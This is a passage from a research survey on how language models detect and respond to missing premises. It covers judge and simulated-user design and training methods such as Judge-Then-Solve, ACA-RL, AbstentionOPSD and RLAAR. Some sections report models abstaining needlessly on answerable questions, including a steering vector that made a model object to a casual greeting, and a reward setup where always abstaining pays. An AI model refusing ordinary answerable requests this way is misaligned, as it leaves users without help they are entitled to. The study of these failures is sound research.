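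A program can grade answers chosen from a fixed list, so they don't need a judge. For free-form replies, people should check a sample of the judge's verdicts, and the judge should not see the expected label. In *MARO*, the judge matched human verdicts on refusals in only 45 of 80 cases, while a set of fixed rules matched them in 67. Researchers should also decide beforehand how to treat hedged replies. One system in the study usually acknowledged that the information was missing and then offered something related. It looks cautious if such replies count as abstentions and overconfident if they count as answers. Reporting refusals, hedges and answers separately lets readers apply their own standard.

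A simulated user that volunteers information can let an agent succeed without knowing what is missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes users so cooperative that they reveal the next hidden requirement when asked "Is there anything else?" The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reveals only facts that match the question. In the dog example, it would give the weight when asked for it, but answer a general question with "Not that I can think of."

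Kamiński and colleagues restrict the user's replies further. A language model chooses which prepared fact answers the question, and the user sends that fact word for word. A person checked 60 exchanges and found 56 correct, with no unwanted disclosures. However, the user answers a general question with the next prepared fact, so an agent can still collect every fact without saying what information is missing.

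Designers need to audit these simulators too. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that another benchmark's developers found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with a simulator they had inherited, and in 16% of those from a new set of tasks that restricted the user more tightly. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal consultations, includes a useful check of whether the simulator replies that it doesn't know when asked for a fact that has been removed from its notes.

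A strict simulator is still unlike most people. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a model trained to imitate users repeated itself more and added demands that were not in the original request, and assistants did worse with it than with ordinary simulators. Some users in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) change their minds. A strict simulator is better for measuring whether an agent can identify what is missing, but estimating how well the agent will cope in practice calls for a more realistic one.

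The order of questions can change the result, as it did when Sadhu and colleagues asked about a new fact's effect before asking for the conclusion. Asking each question in a separate session prevents one answer from influencing another. If the questions must be asked in one conversation, researchers should try both orders and report both results. The same applies to the order of multiple-choice options.

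### Deleted sentences and real requests

When two versions of a question differ by one premise and a model consistently responds to them differently, the premise is very likely the reason. Matched questions therefore work well for testing whether a model can make a particular distinction. They cannot show how often real requests lack a premise, or whether a model will ask about the missing premises that matter to its users.

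Deleting a sentence from a complete problem can also leave clues that something is missing. The remaining text may refer to the deleted fact or be so detailed that the gap stands out. By contrast, an owner who forgets to mention a dog's weight writes the whole message without it. High scores on constructed questions may therefore drop on real ones, as Wagner's hidden-state scores did when all the questions came from one forum.

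People often disagree about what information is sufficient for a real request, and the same problem arises in constructed tests. Kamiński and colleagues generated 504 test conversations, and eight of the researchers checked them. They found that many details labelled as necessary only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. The team corrected the labels and dropped 81 of the conversations. Because the checkers were also authors of the study, outsiders might have disagreed with still more of the labels.

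Suppose somebody asks an agent to book a table for two on Friday evening but doesn't give a time. If six people out of ten would ask what time and four would book for 7 pm, accepting only one response would mean marking several sensible people wrong. Researchers could have several people judge each request independently and publish how they split. A request can have a single correct label if the judges largely agree; otherwise, either response could count as acceptable, unless a wrong guess would have serious consequences or be hard to undo.

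## Training and prompting models to respond to missing premises

### Permission to abstain

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain. Li and Gu's two-sentence prompt, described earlier, raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 16 to 31 percentage points in three small Qwen3 models. With this prompt, the models wrongly abstained on at most 0.6% of solvable questions, and Qwen3-4B's reasoning on unanswerable questions fell from about 4,500 tokens to 1,650.

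Telling a model that it may abstain helps even when its training has rewarded only answers. For *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B in this way and tested it on UMWP, a set of unanswerable school mathematics problems. The model scored 8.8 on a 100-point scale where abstaining earns 50 points, so it abstained, asked or gave a conditional answer on at most 18% of the problems. With an added instruction to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it gave that reply on 74%.

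A prompt's effect depends on its wording. When the prompt only encouraged Qwen3-8B to express uncertainty, the model scored 9.6 on the study's Missing-Premise Benchmark, barely more than with answer-only training. Gu and colleagues used a more specific prompt that told models to check first whether they had all the necessary information. Abstention rose to 52.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 65.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Without any training, the prompt did at least as well as their plain reinforcement learning.

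Even so, these two models still gave unsupported answers to between a third and a half of the incomplete questions. Permission to abstain also seems to help less on hard problems. When Liu and colleagues allowed five models to say "I don't know", the models abstained on 31% to 82% of the UMWP problems but only 17% to 54% of those in SUM, which is based largely on competition problems.

Examples in a prompt can make a small model abstain too often. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a study of questions that depend on dates, examples with the reply "No Answer" made Qwen2.5-1.5B abstain more often both when it should and when it shouldn't.

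### Intervening while the model reasons

A prompt applies to every question, including those with no missing premises. In 2025 Liu and colleagues developed a method that intervenes only when a question appears unanswerable. They trained a probe on hidden states from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. After each segment of the model's reasoning trace, the probe estimates how likely the question is to be unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts a note that information may be missing, with an instruction to stop and output "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on an undefined operation or a missing value. The method also lets the model finish early.

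The table gives results in per cent for 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable SUM problems. All the models already had permission to abstain.

| Model | Abstention, before | Abstention, after | Accuracy on answerable, before | Accuracy on answerable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
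| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

On UMWP, abstention rose by 7 to 30 points, although the probe's training questions came only from SUM.

Stopping a model early is not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B early without giving the instruction, it invented answers to 30.3% of the unanswerable problems, compared with 16.6% without any intervention. A model that has to stop may give an answer based on what it has assumed so far. Probing the hidden states was also a better way to trigger the instruction than relying on the model's interim replies. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 73.9% of the problems when the probe triggered the instruction, compared with 41.6% when an interim "I don't know" triggered it.

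Like Wagner's probe-gated premise checks, the method requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a cruder approach, adding a fixed vector to models' activations to push every reply towards abstention. On three sets of questions that called for abstention, the abstention rate rose from 0–44% to 88–98%. But it also rose on ordinary conversational openers, from 8–14% to 64–90%. In reply to "Hey man, what's up?", a Llama model objected that there was no prior conversation or context.

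### A verdict before the solution

Gu and colleagues' Judge-Then-Solve, published in May 2026, trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. At the start of its reasoning trace, the model lists what the question provides, checks for anything missing, and gives a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and abstain; otherwise, it solves the problem as usual.

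In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The question is how many slices are left. The model notes that the number of slices in the pizza is missing, gives the verdict "unanswerable" and explains why in its reply. (The premises do support a conditional answer, 5n/12 − 2 for a pizza with n slices, but the method doesn't train models to give one.)

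Training starts with 1,091 example responses in this format. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that has four parts:

- Format: 1 point if the response has the required structure.
- Consistency: 1 point if the reply matches the verdict.
- Task: the same reward as in plain reinforcement learning, where needless abstention costs a point. The model gets this part only if the format and consistency are right.
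- Length: between −0.1 and 0.1 points, applied only to failures. Among unsupported answers to incomplete questions, shorter responses do better. Among failures on complete questions, longer ones do.

Leaving length aside, a model earns 3 points for the right response, 2 for a wrong or unsupported answer and 1 for needless abstention. Each total is 2 points higher than under plain reinforcement learning, so the incentive to abstain is no stronger. But a model that writes "unanswerable" and then answers anyway now gets at most 1 point.

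The table compares the untrained models with the three remedies. All figures are percentages except the token counts. "Correct" covers only the complete questions that the model answered.

| Model and method | Abstained, incomplete | Tokens, incomplete | Answered, complete | Correct, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, untrained | 18.6 | 2,606 | 100.0 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt | 52.7 | 715 | 99.6 | 89.1 |
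| DeepSeek 14B, plain RL | 52.7 | 1,765 | 99.4 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 349 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 21.1 | 2,839 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3 30B, prompt | 65.8 | 960 | 98.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, plain RL | 63.6 | 1,200 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4 | 343 | 94.7 | 93.4 |

When the trained models detected a gap, they abstained more than 99% of the time. This is partly because the format requires a model to stop after its verdict, so it cannot then assume a value.

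If needless abstentions count as failures, the share of complete questions answered correctly fell from about 92% to 80% for the DeepSeek model and from about 98% to 88% for Qwen3. This decline is larger than the last column suggests, although Gu and colleagues call it mild.

Putting the verdict first raised the DeepSeek model's abstention rate on incomplete questions by 27 percentage points, but Qwen3's by only 3. With example responses, reinforcement learning and the length reward but no verdict, DeepSeek abstained on 61.1% of these questions and Qwen3 on 69.2%. The researchers trained each version once, so the 3-point difference could be due to chance.

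Tsvilodub and colleagues leave the format free and penalise reasoning that continues after the model has noticed a gap. If a trace has n sentences and the k-th is the first to identify missing information, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

A 40-sentence trace that identifies the gap in sentence 10 incurs a penalty of 0.375. Models could avoid the penalty by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found no sign that any did. In four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention rose by 14.7% on average, traces became 44% shorter and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Rewarding only right responses also improved abstention and preserved accuracy about as well, so the main benefit of the penalty is shorter reasoning.

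### Rewarding questions and conditional answers

The methods so far treat abstention as the goal. ACA-RL, which *Ask, Condition or Abstain* introduced in August 2026, gives more credit for replies that help to supply the missing premise.

To create training questions, a language model breaks a solvable problem into its premises and maps how the solution depends on them. It then deletes or alters a premise the answer depends on and rewrites the problem to read naturally. In one original problem, a contest with ten questions gives 5 points for each correct answer and takes away 2 for each wrong one. Olivia answers every question and scores 29, so she got seven right. The altered version replaces these point values with a statement that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them.

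Another model classifies each reply to an altered problem. Asking for the missing premise scores 1.0, a conditional answer 0.6, abstention 0.3, stating an assumption −0.3 and silent fabrication −1.0. In Olivia's problem, a conditional answer would be (29 + 10*b*)/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of points added for a correct answer and *b* is the number subtracted for a wrong one.

About 30% of the training questions lacked a premise. The comparison methods were answer-only training on complete problems and training to say "I don't know", which gives full credit for that reply when a question is unanswerable. In the table, MPB is the score from 0 to 100 on the Missing-Premise Benchmark, and GSM8K is the percentage of ordinary school mathematics problems answered correctly.

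| Training | Qwen3-8B, MPB | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-14B, MPB | Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MPB | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69 | 29.20 | 88.02 | 3.28 | 80.36 |
| Answer-only | 8.66 | 93.85 | 5.29 | 94.84 | 6.18 | 84.15 |
| "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02 | 49.43 | 89.72 | 51.29 | 83.28 |
| ACA-RL | 51.73 | 91.50 | 57.20 | 90.60 | 53.56 | 81.43 |

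Answer-only training made both Qwen3 models better at mathematics but much worse at handling missing premises. ACA-RL reversed that decline. It kept about three-quarters of the mathematics gain for Qwen3-8B but less than two-fifths for Qwen3-14B.

Its advantage over training to say "I don't know" is less impressive. Qwen3-8B scored 51.73, barely above the 50 it would have scored by abstaining on every benchmark problem, although its average may reflect a mix of questions, conditional answers and fabrications. Abstention appeared early in training, and conditional answers and questions gradually replaced some of it.

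Training and evaluation also share one rubric. The benchmark gives its highest scores to the replies that ACA-RL rewards most, whereas the comparison method did not train models to prefer asking over saying "I don't know". The UMWP and SUM results use the same scale, so they are not independent of the rubric either. When the researchers counted only whether models said "I don't know" after an instruction allowing it, the comparison method did better than ACA-RL, with 95.2% against 91.3% on UMWP and 91.2% against 84.9% on SUM. People agreed with the judge's classifications in 95% to 98% of sampled cases, so the doubt is more about how many points each kind of reply should get than about whether the replies were classified correctly.

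In shorter training runs, raising the proportion of incomplete questions from 10% to 50% increased Qwen3-8B's benchmark score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 82.1%.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes another way to make abstention more useful, which is to train the model to explain, after refusing, what prevents an answer. Refusals also improved on two benchmarks that the training did not use, though one of them was SelfAware, where a model can identify many of the unanswerable questions from their vocabulary alone.

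### Learning from one problem

Li and Gu's AbstentionOPSD, published in November 2026, trains a model to respond as if it had been given an abstention prompt. It uses two copies of the model. The teacher stays fixed and receives the two-sentence prompt, while the student receives only the problem, in this case the payphone call with no opening rate.

The student writes a response, and the teacher reads the same text. At each point, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token v:

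Σᵥ P_student(v) × ln(P_student(v) / P_teacher(v)).

The sum is zero if the copies agree. Suppose the student has just noted that the opening rate is missing, and would assume a rate with probability 0.8 and abstain with probability 0.2, while the teacher's probabilities are reversed. The sum is then 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln 0.25, or about 0.83. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average of these sums. It takes ten updates, each based on 32 responses to the same problem, and needs no correct answers or labels.

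The table gives the percentage of right responses on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions. The trained models no longer saw the prompt.

| Model | Unanswerable, original | Unanswerable, prompt | Unanswerable, trained | Answerable, original | Answerable, prompt | Answerable, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5 | 69.6 | 64.1 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0 | 74.8 | 86.1 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 87.1 |
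| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 78.7 | 85.9 | 92.1 | 90.0 | 89.1 |

The two larger students abstained more than their prompted teachers. One likely reason is that the training included no solvable problems, which would have discouraged abstention. Needless abstention also rose from zero to 3.2% for Qwen3-4B and 2.6% for Qwen3-8B. The smallest model did worse after training than with the prompt alone. Its overall accuracy peaked at 80.4% after four updates and fell to 73.1% by the tenth, so a developer would need test questions to know when to stop training.

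When Li and Gu restored the sentence with the opening rate and trained Qwen3-4B on the complete problem, the model handled 45.8% of unanswerable questions correctly, slightly fewer than before training. The gain from training on the incomplete version therefore depended on the missing premise. However, training on another solvable problem raised the figure to 60.9%, so some of the effect may not depend on missing information.

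The subject of the prompt made little difference. Five short prompts with no mathematics, such as one about an unnamed option chosen under an unstated rule, raised the figure to 76.7% on average. A request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, raised it to 76.2%.

Li and Gu emphasise that training on one unanswerable problem beat training on a mixed set of 1,120 solvable and unanswerable problems, which reached 76.7%. But training on 672 different unanswerable problems reached 83.4%, with less needless abstention (1.2%), so most of the advantage over the mixed set seems to come from leaving out solvable problems. Two of the six other unanswerable problems they tried produced almost no gain.

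### Willingness to act and ability to detect

Li and Gu argue that their training changes how the model responds to a missing premise more than its ability to detect one. The probe results described earlier support this. So does the success of a request that contains no question, since such a request could hardly teach a model how to find a missing number.

In its traces, Qwen3-4B also explicitly identified the problem more often after training, in 356 of the 404 unanswerable questions, up from 316. Even after identifying the problem, it gave an unsupported answer to 135 questions before training and 16 afterwards. If it had still identified the problem in only 316 questions after training, the lower rate of answering anyway would have produced about three-quarters of the improvement.

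The results for Judge-Then-Solve are more mixed. Qwen3-30B initially detected gaps in 52.9% of incomplete questions. Gu and colleagues' prompt, which told the model to look for gaps, raised this to 72.8%, about the same as the 72.9% it reached after Judge-Then-Solve training. The DeepSeek model's detection rate rose from 45.3% to 56.5% with the prompt, but to 88.7% with training. Before training, abstaining whenever it noticed a gap would have given it only about half the abstention rate it reached afterward.

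Willingness therefore explains most of the gain in Li and Gu's experiment, but not in DeepSeek's case. A higher detection rate could still come from more thorough checking rather than a new ability, because the required format makes the model look for gaps every time. Researchers could test this by giving the untrained model the same checklist and example responses in its prompt.

### Costs, transfer and model size

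The table compares the methods on answerable questions and on material unlike their training questions.

| Method | Parameters (billions) | Cost on answerable questions | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention during reasoning | 7–14 | Accuracy changed by −2.5 to +0.7 points | Other mathematics problems |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 14 and 30 | Needless abstention on 5% to 8% | History, science and medicine |
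| Penalty for continued reasoning | 4–8 | Accuracy fell by 3 points | None: same benchmarks as training |
| ACA-RL | 8 and 14 | GSM8K accuracy 2.4 to 4.2 points below answer-only training | Other mathematics problems |
| AbstentionOPSD | 1.7–8 | Needless abstention on 0.3% to 3.2% | History and science |

The methods' drawbacks were measured on different questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. AbstentionOPSD has the clearest evidence of transfer, because training on a problem about a phone call raised Qwen3-4B's abstention on unanswerable graduate-level science questions to 72.5%. Li and Gu warn that longer training increases needless abstention on hard science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can resemble a missing premise. Gu and colleagues' main results average over all subjects, so they don't show how well the method works on the medical cases.

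All of these models are small by current standards. A frontier model might already do much of this when prompted, in which case training would add less.

Judge-Then-Solve and ACA-RL use training questions that are either complete or missing something essential. Neither deliberately includes cases like the 50 mg tablet, where the missing detail makes no difference, so a model could learn to abstain whenever a detail seems missing. *Pause or Fabricate?* does distinguish essential sentences from redundant ones in its training data.

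The evaluations in the table also end after one reply. ACA-RL gives its highest reward for a clarifying question, but the user never responds, so the model doesn't learn to use the answer or to ask again if the answer isn't enough.

### Training over several turns

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training models both to detect missing premises and to update their conclusions later. Its method, RLAAR, splits mathematics and programming problems into pieces and reveals one piece per turn. In most training conversations, the model eventually receives every piece and earns 1 point if its final answer is correct. In the rest, the conversation ends before all the pieces have arrived, and the model earns 1 point if its last reply is "Abstain".

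Training begins with complete problems, then moves on to problems split into two pieces, then three, and so on up to five. The model advances when its average reward reaches 80% of what it earned on complete problems.

Before training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy when it received instructions in pieces was 62.6% of its accuracy when it received them all at once, averaged over four kinds of task. Training raised this ratio to 75.1%. The rate at which the model abstained when pieces were still missing rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Accuracy with instructions in pieces also rose on database queries, which were not in the training data, from 46.1% to 63.2%.

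Only 10% of the conversations ended early. When the proportion was 50%, Qwen3-1.7B abstained correctly 92.8% of the time, but its accuracy with instructions in pieces fell to 27.4% of its accuracy with complete ones. The reward makes this likely, because a model that abstains needlessly loses only the chance of a correct answer. Let m be the share of conversations that end early and p the model's accuracy when every piece arrives. Always answering yields an average reward of (1 − m)p, and always abstaining yields m. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got about 30% of the mathematics and programming problems right when they came in pieces. If p is 0.3, always abstaining yields a higher reward once m exceeds 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. In the experiments, performance held up when m was 20% and fell when it was 30%.

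RLAAR doesn't train a model to ask for missing information, because the next piece arrives whatever the model says. New pieces only add to earlier ones, so the model may have to correct its own premature answer but never has to handle a premise the user withdraws or replaces. Li and colleagues reward only the last reply, so a guess partway through lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong final answer.

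None of these methods trains a model to detect a missing premise, ask for it and later revise its answer. ACA-RL rewards asking but ends the conversation there, and the fine-tuning on withdrawn premises described earlier starts from questions that can already be answered from their premises. A training conversation that covered all three steps could begin with a dog owner asking for a dose without giving the dog's weight. The model would be rewarded separately for asking for the weight, for answering "60 mg" when the owner reports 12 kg, and for changing the dose to 50 mg when the scale turns out to read 2 kg too high.
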